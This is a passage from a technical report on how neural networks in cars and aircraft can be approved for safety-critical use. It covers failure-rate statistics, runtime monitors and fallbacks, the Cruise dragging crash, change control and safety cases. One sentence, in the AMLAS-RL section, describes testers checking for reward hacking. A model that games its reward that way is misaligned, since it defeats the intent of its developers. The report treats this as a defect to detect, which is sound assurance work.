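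Strictly, the count of failure-free hours restarts whenever developers retrain a network or update other software, because the system has changed. Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions because smaller groups would give less certain results, and relies on a separate safety review for each new release. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles at the current pace. Even with no failures, those miles would support an upper bound no lower than $4.4 \times 10^{-6}$ failures per hour.

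Developers can also invalidate a test by using it repeatedly. Suppose they try 20 networks on the same test set, and each is just bad enough to have a 5 percent chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on one test set can undermine the guarantee unless developers control it carefully. One remedy is to divide the 5 percent by 20. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate from $3/n$ to about $6/n$, so the test must be twice as large to establish the same bound.

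### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a network can perform on new data than on the data used to measure it. For a finished network and $n$ independent test images, one standard bound states with 95 percent confidence that

$$\text{real error} \le \text{test error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

If the network makes no errors on a million images, the general formula gives an upper bound of 0.12 percent on its real error rate, and the rule of three gives 0.0003 percent. The second bound is about 400 times tighter because the rule of three applies only when the test finds no errors, whereas the general formula has to hold for any error rate.

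Other bounds start from the error on the training images, so developers would not need to collect a separate test set. But training selects a network because it does well on those images, and some of that success may be luck. If training could have produced any of $M$ networks, a simple bound replaces $\ln 20$ with $\ln(20M)$. A network with ten million weights of 32 bits each has $2^{320{,}000{,}000}$ possible versions. With a million training images, the formula then gives an upper limit of 1,050 percent on the error, which is correct but useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Reducing the limit to 1 percent would take about a trillion images.

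Trained networks do far better than this, partly because training does not choose freely among all those versions. Newer bounds partly account for this and are much tighter, but the error rates they guarantee are still usually in the percent range, while a safety target may allow one error in a million or fewer. They also assume that new data comes from the same distribution as the training data, so their guarantees do not cover snowy images if the training images contain no snow.

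EASA started the MLEAP research project to find methods that could support the approval of machine learning in aviation. One of its three technical tasks was to quantify generalisation guarantees. The researchers surveyed existing methods, tried the promising ones on small problems, and then applied them to transcribing air traffic control radio, avoiding drone collisions and inspecting aircraft by camera. Their final report, in May 2024, proposed a general development process and a set of recommendations. These can help an assessor judge how a developer worked, but the assessor cannot use them to convert a test score into a failure rate in flight.

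### Simulation, importance sampling and prior evidence

Simulation offers more driving in less time. A thousand simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete three billion hours in about three and a half years. Simulators can also recreate situations too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

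The estimate is only as accurate as the simulator. If one real hour in a million contains something the simulator cannot produce, such as an unusual reflection that blinds the camera, no amount of simulated driving can support a claimed failure rate of $10^{-9}$. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Zhao and colleagues, who want a firmer statistical basis for claims about how realistic a simulation is and for deciding when to stop testing.

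Importance sampling makes simulation more efficient by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. If situation $x$ has probability $P(x)$ on the road and $Q(x)$ in the simulator, each failure in that situation counts as $P(x)/Q(x)$ of a failure. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in one encounter in 10,000, and the simulator includes this in half of its runs. Each failure then counts as $0.0001/0.5$, or one 5,000th. If the network fails in 50 of the 5,000 runs with a child, out of 10,000 runs in total, the estimated failure rate is

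$$\frac{50 \times \frac{1}{5{,}000}}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million runs to produce as many of these failures. But if children run out ten times as often as the developers believe, the estimate is ten times too low. The method can also miss failures in situations that nobody thought dangerous. Suppose the network fails in one ordinary encounter in 100,000. These failures would be ten times as common on the road as those involving the child, but the other 5,000 runs would probably include none of them.

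Developers can also reduce the number of tests by using evidence from earlier systems or from the way they built the network. Bayesian methods combine this prior evidence with the test results, but an assessor can rarely justify a complete probability distribution for the failure rate. With conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad use, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

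Suppose an assessor has confidence $a$, before any tests, that the miss rate is at most one in 100,000, and wants 95 percent confidence that it is at most one in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly one in 100,000 with probability $a$ and otherwise just above one in 10,000. After $n$ successes, the confidence that the claim is true is

$$\frac{a\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{a\,(1-10^{-5})^n + (1-a)(1-10^{-4})^n}$$

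If $a$ is 90 percent, about 8,300 successes are enough, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. If $a$ is 50 percent, it takes about 33,000. The saving comes entirely from the prior confidence, so the assessor needs good evidence for it. Related methods carry evidence over from one version of a system to the next, but they rely on assumptions, for example that the change improved the system.

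### Conventional software has no measured failure rate either

Critics could object that these demands are unfair to neural networks. DO-178C attaches no failure rate to its software levels, and ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures but not for software. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody could verify an extremely low failure rate for conventional flight software, yet aircraft fly with that software. Ladkin (2005) recommends that people stop claiming such rates when nobody can demonstrate them.

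The objection holds against any standard that would require developers to demonstrate a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ by testing alone, but it is less convincing at moderate rates. Assessors accept conventional software largely because they can trace its requirements, review its code and measure how much of that code the tests exercised. These checks reveal little about a trained network. Engineers also expect to correct every fault they find in conventional software, but the developers of a pedestrian detector know that it will keep making some mistakes. They need at least a rough idea of how often it makes them to decide whether it is safe.

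Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify the reliability of conventional software in some cases but probably not in all, so it is unlikely to become an objective in a standard. He concludes that developers who merely follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

### Statistical requirements for a standard

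A standard should require developers to define what counts as a failure and as an independent trial before testing. For the braking function, a trial could be one encounter with one pedestrian, however many images it contains. Developers should report the upper bound on the failure rate instead of the observed rate for each important set of conditions. Showing a miss rate of at most one in 10,000 in each of six difficult conditions would take at least 180,000 encounters, a large but realistic number for a car manufacturer.

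Developers should test the network on data they haven't seen before and record every network they try on it. If they use simulation, they should run some of the same situations on real roads or test tracks and show that the network fails at similar rates in both. If they rely on prior confidence in the network, they should support it with evidence that an outside assessor can examine. After an update, they should either repeat the tests or justify each result they carry over.

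The standard would also need to limit how low a failure rate developers can claim from statistical evidence alone. With current fleets, that limit is probably around $10^{-6}$ or $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour for a large robotaxi company, while the maker of a new product could support only a much weaker claim. For stricter targets, developers would have to add other evidence or make the network's role less critical, for example by adding an independent backup. The draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 cautiously caps the integrity level for machine learning.

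Finally, manufacturers should have to report how much their systems operate as well as how often they fail. IIHS considers the current American reporting system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars. The system lacks even the number of miles driven for every company except Waymo.

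## Monitoring, fallback and changes after approval

Neither proof nor testing is enough to verify a large perception network, so developers often try to make the system's safety depend less on it. If a simpler component can check the network while it runs and override it in time, only the simpler component has to meet the highest integrity level. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this approach, known as run-time assurance, the most likely near-term way to certify advanced aircraft controllers until engineers can prove more about neural networks.

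The idea is older than today's networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to 1998 work on control systems and to a 2001 article by Sha that describes it as using simplicity to control complexity. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend the same arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models.

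### How the parts work together

Suppose a neural network steers a delivery drone that must never fly over a certain village. The system then works in four steps.

1. The network reads the sensors and proposes a command, such as a speed and direction.
2. A runtime monitor, written as conventional software, compares the drone's position with a limit.
3. While the drone is within the limit, a switch passes the network's commands to the motors.
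4. If the drone crosses the limit, the switch passes on the commands of a fallback controller instead, which brakes the drone to a hover.

The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the village. A drone flying at its top speed of 20 metres per second, and able to slow by 4 metres per second every second, needs $20^2/(2 \times 4) = 50$ metres to stop. If detecting the problem and switching to the fallback take half a second, it covers another 10 metres. The limit must therefore be at least 60 metres plus a safety margin outside the village. The drone then stays out however badly the network steers, provided the other parts work.

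The US Air Force has used a similar system on F-16 fighters for years, but with a human pilot instead of a neural network. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, pulls up and hands control back to the pilot.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, turns this architecture into requirements. ASTM is an American standards organisation, and it wrote the practice mainly for drones. The designer must work out in which situations the protection applies. If $F_i$ is the set of situations in which fallback $i$ keeps the aircraft safe, and $M_j$ the set in which monitor $j$ detects misbehaviour, the system is covered in

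$$D = \Big(\bigcup_i F_i\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j M_j\Big)$$

and the designer must ensure that nobody uses it anywhere else. If the drone's monitor needs satellite positioning and its fallback can hover only in light wind, the drone may fly only where it has both. The designer must also account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

The monitor, switch and fallback must meet the integrity level that the safety assessment requires. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that this is aviation's level A if a failure of the network's function would be catastrophic. The network itself doesn't have to meet that level, although ASTM advises designers not to use the scheme to make up for a poor network.

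This is a good solution for the drone, because position and speed are easy to measure without the network. It is much harder to apply to the braking function. The argument has three premises, all of them doubtful for perception: the monitor detects danger in time, the fallback is safe, and the monitor and fallback do not fail together with the network or with each other.

### Whether the monitor detects danger in time

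A monitor for the braking function would have to detect when the network has missed a pedestrian. No simple measurement reveals this, so researchers look for indirect signs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor. One checks whether the system is inside its ODD, for example from an aircraft's position. Another detects distribution shift by comparing the input with the training data. The third checks the network's internal values or outputs for signs of an error.

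They built a simple version of each for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing, and tested them on 2,212 synthetic images. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images wrongly rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
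| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught half of the errors, but they rejected 41 percent of all images to do so. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. For a pilot relying on the accepted images, the error rate would fall only from 20.2 to 17.7 percent.

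The test was strict, since it counted a runway as found only if the network's box overlapped the true one by at least 70 percent. The monitor of operating conditions also keeps the system in conditions where its other evidence applies, a benefit these figures do not measure. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

In pedestrian detection, standard methods gave a similar result and a newer method did better. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, used everyday photographs in which a common detector found 64.3 percent of the people. They set each monitor to raise a false alarm on about 5 percent of the images in which the detector had found everybody. In the images accepted by three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs, the detector had found between 65.1 and 65.5 percent of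 the people, hardly an improvement. Most of the missed people were in photographs that did not look unusual, so monitors that search for unusual images had little to flag.

Their own monitor is a network trained on examples of the detector's mistakes. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network. The detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the images the monitor accepted. In rain, snow and fog, which were not in the training data, the monitor raised this share by less, from 66.1 to 71.4 percent.

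That is real progress, but the false alarms would be a problem in a car. At thirty images a second, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce an average of 1.5 false alarms every second. Making the network more reliable would not solve this. Suppose the network fails in one encounter in 10,000, and a monitor catches 80 percent of failures with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. In 100,000 encounters, it would catch 8 of the 10 failures and raise about 5,000 false alarms. If each alarm triggered hard braking, the monitor would probably cause more crashes than it prevented.

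Monitors that check a vehicle's planned movement also miss many unsafe plans. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested several on a driving model that writes out its reasoning before choosing a path. Nine of the model's 100 plans were unsafe, and the conventional safety monitors each flagged between 0 and 4 of those. Nine cases are too few for a precise miss rate, but the monitors caught far fewer than a high integrity level would require.

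A trained monitor also undermines the original argument, which depended on the monitor being simple enough to verify. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that the logic that decides when to switch may itself need machine learning, which would make the whole scheme at least as hard to assure as the network it protects. A monitor could instead rely on formal proof. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, suggest that it could accept only inputs inside regions where a verifier has proved that the network's answer stays the same. This may work for a network with a few numerical inputs, but for camera images the proved regions are so small that nearly every new image would fall outside them.

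### Whether the fallback is safe: the Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human-driven car in the next lane had struck her first and thrown her into the driverless car's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from the reports of an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

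The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. About a twentieth of a second later it began to move again, because its software was designed to pull the car over after many kinds of collision. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The pull-over was a fallback. Developers of self-driving cars call its goal a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman notes that the risk is not necessarily minimal, despite the name. Any movement was dangerous with a person under the car, although leaving the traffic lane is sensible after a light scrape, and Cruise had faced public criticism for cars that stopped and blocked the street.

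Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software could pull over or stay where it was, depending on factors such as the place of impact and the apparent severity. It wrongly classified this crash as a side collision and chose to pull over. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, even the lower rate is once every 4 million hours, which is too frequent for SIL 3. The recall covered 950 copies of the software, and the corrected version would have kept the car still.

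The commissioned investigation identified no failure of hardware or software. Yet the car had lost track of the pedestrian and misclassified the collision, and a mapping error was one reason it moved. Koopman concludes that developers have to look for limits in what a system can do, as well as for defects. Ordering every car to stay put would create other hazards, for instance on a railway crossing. A fallback therefore needs its own operational design domain (ODD) and its own evidence. If ASTM's coverage rule had applied to cars, Cruise would have had to show that pulling over was safe after every collision in which the car might do it. Where the company could not show this, the car could have waited for a person to decide. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving.

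The braking function poses a different difficulty when its monitor indicates that the network may have missed a person. The system must then either brake for someone it cannot locate or rely on a driver who has not reacted, and neither is clearly safe. If the monitor indicates a possible false alarm instead, the fallback can be to leave the brakes alone and let the driver decide.

### Whether the parts fail independently

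Suppose the network misses a dangerous situation once in 1,000 demands, and a second channel that should catch the miss also fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail together with a probability of $10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$, or once in a million demands. Now suppose that 10 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability becomes

$$0.1 \times 10^{-3} + (0.9 \times 10^{-3})^2 \approx 1.01 \times 10^{-4}$$

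or about once in 10,000 demands, which is 100 times worse. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. Making the second channel's separate failures ten times rarer would reduce the total by less than 1 percent. To get down to two joint failures in a million, the developers would have to reduce the shared portion from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, and showing that they had done so would take an enormous amount of test data.

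Some shared causes of failure are easy to see, such as a camera blinded by the sun, which disables every channel that uses it. Aircraft often carry three or four copies of a computer, which vote to identify a faulty one. This protects against broken hardware, but identical copies of a network make the same mistakes, so voting doesn't detect them.

Another, less obvious shared cause is noise in the images. In the runway experiment, the monitor that read the network's internal values caught 20 percent of the errors on ordinary images. When Dario and colleagues added strong noise, the network failed on 82 percent of the images and this monitor caught only 6 percent of the failures, because the noise also corrupted the values it relied on. The monitor that looked only at general properties such as brightness caught all of these failures, but only because it rejected every image.

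In the San Francisco crash, too, one weakness in perception contributed to both the collision and the dragging that followed. The Cruise car began to lose track of the pedestrian about two seconds before it hit her, and braked too late to avoid her. The software that chose the fallback relied on the same tracking, so it got her position wrong. A much simpler check limited the harm. It stopped the car after detecting that a wheel was spinning and that the car was not moving as commanded, without detecting that anybody was there. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

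Designers can look for shared causes before anyone is hurt. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) did this for a neural network intended to fly a full-scale aircraft under a run-time assurance system, and derived safety requirements from the scenarios it found. Such an analysis can remove the causes that analysts think of, but it cannot measure how many remain. F3269 is less demanding. Under it, several monitors "may" use different methods and inputs, and the standard uses "may" only for options.

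### When the network changes

Developers retrain networks to correct faults, cover new conditions or suit a new camera. Retraining can alter every weight, so a change intended to improve detection at night may also affect detection by day. Proofs and test results for the old version may therefore not hold for the new one.

With run-time assurance, the developer can replace the network without reopening most of the approval if the safety argument depends on the monitor, switch and fallback. ASTM revised its practice in 2021 partly to allow this. For the drone, the 60-metre calculation holds whatever the new network does. An argument that depends on a monitor reading the network's internal values would not hold after such a change, because retraining changes what those values mean. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* therefore allows for having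 to update the network, its monitor and the safety case together.

Where approval depends on the network, a regulator has three main options. One is to require re-approval, so that an assessor examines the new version as if it were a new product. This gives the most protection against a harmful update, but a slow process delays fixes for known faults in vehicles already on the road and discourages small improvements.

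The second option is to accept regression evidence, meaning tests that show the new version still does what the old one did. Developers need to compare the two versions case by case and in each important set of conditions, because a better overall score can hide new failures. Suppose the old braking network misses 10 people in 10,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 6. If 5 of those 6 are wheelchair users whom the old version detected, the update has created a new hazard. Regression tests also cannot expose a fault that both versions share. Cruise's recall covered software from two years of releases, and comparing one release with the next would not have revealed that the car could drag somebody.

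The third option is a change plan that the regulator approves in advance. The clearest example is from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

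According to the FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, from December 2024, a plan should have three parts. The description lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The protocol states how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the network, test the result and release the update, including the criteria each new version has to meet. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The manufacturer should not release a version that fails the criteria, and a change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

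A 2019 FDA discussion paper describes hypothetical software that raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to reduce false alarms while detecting as many unstable patients as before, which the plan allows. Later the manufacturer finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance. Advertising this ability would require a new review because it would change what doctors use the device for.

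A plan for the braking function could work the same way. It might let the manufacturer add images of pedestrians at night, as long as the miss rate does not rise in any of the listed conditions and the false-alarm rate stays below its limit. It would not cover a new type of camera or a higher top speed.

Such a plan is a good compromise because the regulator judges the method before the manufacturer has an update to defend, but it has weaknesses. The FDA agrees the criteria with each manufacturer and sets no general thresholds, so the plan is only as strict as that agreement. Small losses can also accumulate. If each version may have a miss rate up to 5 percent higher than the last, ten updates could raise it by $1.05^{10} - 1$, or 63 percent. And many medical AI products advise a doctor, who may notice a bad result, whereas a car's brakes act before anybody can check.

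### Requirements for monitoring and change

F3269 already contains much of what a standard should include on architecture, such as the coverage rule and the treatment of delays. It requires the monitor to detect behaviour that will take the system out of the safe state, but sets no limit on how often the monitor may miss such behaviour. It leaves the false-alarm rate to the designer and addresses it only in a recommendation.

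A common standard would have to require measured rates for both at each integrity level. Developers should measure them against the network's actual errors, since a monitor can be good at recognising unfamiliar images and still miss most errors. They should also report the error rate that remains in the accepted inputs and compare the monitor with one that rejects the same share of inputs at random. The runway monitors would have looked much weaker on that comparison than on the share of errors caught.

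The standard should require evidence that the fallback works in every situation that can trigger it, including the moments after a collision. Developers should not multiply the failure rates of two channels unless they have tested both on the same difficult inputs and counted how often they fail together. Without such data, they should assume that some share of one channel's failures also affects the other, and the standard should set a minimum for that share. If the share is 10 percent, adding a second channel reduces the failure rate by a factor of about ten, or roughly one safety integrity level (SIL).

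Every update should come with a list of the earlier evidence that still applies, an explanation of why it does, and new tests to replace the evidence that doesn't. Developers should retest the monitor with each new network and compare each version with both the previous one and the one originally approved. If they use a change plan, it should name the permitted changes, set the pass criteria before retraining starts, and require a way to restore the previous version quickly. A network that keeps learning while in use could meet these conditions only if no change took effect until it had passed the same tests.

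## The safety case: arguing that the evidence is enough

By now the maker of the braking function might have proofs of robustness around some images, an upper bound on the network's miss rate, and a monitor that catches some errors. None of these shows by itself that the car is safe. In a safety case, the maker states what "safe" means for the product and explains step by step why the evidence, taken together, is enough. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports that standards and regulations in several industries, including cars, railway signalling and defence equipment, now require safety cases.

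### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car brakes in time for a person in the road". Evidence is a test result, analysis or other record that directly supports a claim. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without support.

Safety engineers also record doubts, which they call defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes reasons to think a claim is false from reasons to distrust its support. If the claim is that a car brakes for pedestrians, and the car once failed to brake for a wheelchair user, that failure is a rebutting defeater because it counts against the claim. If all the test pedestrians were dummies, that is an undercutting defeater, because the tests support the claim less well, though it may still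 be true.

A short case for the braking function, with illustrative figures, might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | In its ODD, the function has at most one dangerous failure of each kind in a million hours |
| Argument | The hazard analysis found two kinds of dangerous failure, so it is enough to limit both |
| Claim A | The car fails to brake for a person at most once in a million hours |
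| Assumption for A | An emergency that needs automatic braking happens at most once in 10,000 hours |
| Evidence for A | 300 independent test emergencies without a miss |
| Claim B | The car brakes dangerously for no reason at most once in a million hours |
| Evidence for B | 3 million hours in customers' cars, with the function disconnected from the brakes, without a dangerous false alarm |

The test emergencies support a miss rate of at most one in 100, which is low enough for claim A only if the assumption about how often emergencies happen is correct. If emergencies happen once in 1,000 hours, the argument fails even with the same test results. An assessor could also doubt that there are only two kinds of dangerous failure. The Cruise crash was a third kind, because part of the harm came from what the car did after the collision.

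Real cases are much larger. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses a 317-element case for an adaptive cruise control system and a 506-element case for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

### The six stages of AMLAS

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes AMLAS's six stages, which produce 34 documents and other items of evidence.

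1. **Scoping.** Developers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the network has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable requirements for the network, such as a maximum miss rate at 35 metres.
3. **Data.** They specify what data they need and prepare separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the network, record their design choices and test the result on the internal test data.
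5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the network test it on data that had no influence on training.
6. **Deployment.** Developers install the network in the system, test the two together, and record the errors they expect and how the system will handle them.

Each stage ends with an argument that becomes part of the safety case, and if a stage fails, the developers return to an earlier one. AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct and leaves the details to each project. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) add that AMLAS concentrates on evidence from development and does not fully cover networks that keep learning while in use.

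York's researchers wrote AMLAS for supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, so there is no fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method into AMLAS-RL, in which the third stage produces three plans instead of three data sets. The developers follow a training plan and an internal test plan, while a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see. The safety requirements apply to whole sequences of actions, because a single action is often neither safe nor unsafe by itself. Testers also look for reward hacking, in which the network earns its reward in an unintended way.

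Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out.

| Measure | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hits the obstacle | at most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The targeted tests exposed a weakness that the random ones had missed, which is a good result for the method, and Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. But the random tests are also weaker evidence than they appear. With 500 trials, the margin of error on 60.8 percent is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60. An average of 15.5 steps in an unsafe zone also doesn't show that the vehicle "will not" spend more than 20 there, as the requirement states, because individual trials could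 exceed the average.

### UL 4600

The best-known standard built around the safety case is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020. The third and current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added driverless trucks. The standard covers vehicles that operate without human supervision, so it doesn't apply to the braking function as long as a driver is responsible for the car, although the maker could still use parts of it.

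UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists many topics for it to address, but prescribes no design or test method. In the draft, for example, a developer claiming that a vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough had to report at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects, but could choose how to measure them (*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, 2021). The standard sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk (Underwriters Laboratories, 2020). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case has to define what "safe" means. The standard describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

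Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, argues in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that this freedom prevents the standard from tying developers to outdated technology. A developer can also use UL 4600 together with ISO 26262. However, the same freedom means that two companies can both conform to UL 4600 while accepting very different risks.

Conformance to UL 4600 is voluntary. UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes the standard, names the driverless truck company Gatik as a user. It also describes a bill in the US Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, that would require makers of automated trucks to present a safety case showing that the truck is at least as safe as one without the automated system. That would supply a benchmark that UL 4600 lacks, though somebody would still have to decide how to measure whether a truck meets it.

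### SMIRK, a published safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. Borg and colleagues built a pedestrian braking system called SMIRK so that they could publish its code, its data and the complete AMLAS safety case for its machine-learning component. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and they warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

Its ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on an empty country road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that differ too much from the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as traffic cones. If the detector rejects an object even once, the system ignores that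 object from then on.

The simulator offered eight human figures. The developers trained the network on three of them, and engineers from another company tested it on three others, using 208,884 images. These are the engineers' results for four of the six performance requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
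| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system with the detector meets all its requirements. But for the last row, they used a limit of 3 percent, while the written requirement allows only 1 percent. Under the written requirements, the network alone fails on false detections, and the network with the detector fails on repeated misses.

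The detector also did more harm than the overall results show. It raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972, and all the additional misses were within 50 metres, where they are most dangerous. About 2,600 of the 2,972 misses involved one figure, a male construction worker, presumably because he looked too different from the people in the training data. The report on the tests names children as the most difficult group, which is true at long range but not within the 80 metres that the requirements cover.

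In tests of the complete system, the car started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, but hit the pedestrian in two of them. Both counted as passed because the criterion was only that the car should brake. In one, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it hit her at 15.99 metres per second after starting at 16. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it should have slowed to between 3 and 4 metres per second, so an assessor would want to know why the brakes had so little effect.

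Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The only objects the network had to tell apart from people were simple shapes such as cones and cubes, every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and the system is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. They also say they took the 93 percent limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked it in their own tests; they did not derive it from the number of collisions that would be acceptable.

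Outsiders can find these problems only because SMIRK's developers published so much. A confidential safety case could contain the same problems, so finding them here doesn't make SMIRK a bad project.

### Authors who look for confirmation

People who write a safety case usually want the product approved, and they tend to favour evidence for what they already believe. Diemert and colleagues note that this bias has contributed to severe accidents. Published cases also rarely record doubts about their own arguments, known as defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers and found only six safety arguments with defeaters, including some by the researchers' own team.

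Bloomfield and Rushby designed the *Assurance 2.0* framework (2020) partly to counter this. Authors first build an argument in which, as far as possible, the larger claim follows logically from the smaller ones. They then search systematically for defeaters, and either answer each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. They aim for a conclusion that no credible new information would overturn. For SMIRK, somebody might have asked whether the anomaly detector would reject people in unusual clothes. The test results, broken down by figure, would have shown immediately whether it did.

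The search for doubts still depends on what the people conducting it can think of. Chen and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to break down a case that makes sure authors cover every relevant concern. Language models can suggest doubts that the authors missed. In the study with the cruise control and CERN cases, reviewers scored the parts of 171 AI-written defeaters as absent, generic or specific. Authors can also fill a case with doubts that are easy to answer, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

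### Expressing confidence as a number

If assessors could calculate their confidence in the main claim, a standard could set a minimum. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate this confidence. In most of them, an analyst assigns a number to each piece of evidence and then combines the numbers by a mathematical rule, for example in a Bayesian network, which links the probabilities of related statements.

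The result depends heavily on how the claims are related. Suppose the main claim needs ten smaller claims to be true, and the assessor is 95 percent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, each judged 95 percent likely to be true. The probability that all ten are true is 0.95 if they are all true or all false together, and $1 - 10 \times 0.05 = 0.50$ if no two can be false at once. The same ten judgements are therefore consistent with any figure from 50 to 95 percent, and an assessor seldom has data on how the claims depend on one another.

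A simpler proposal is to report how many of the recorded defeaters the authors have resolved, writing 8|10 for eight out of ten. This avoids false precision but is easy to manipulate. If the authors add 20 trivial defeaters and resolve them all, the score rises to 28|30, even though the two serious defeaters are still unresolved.

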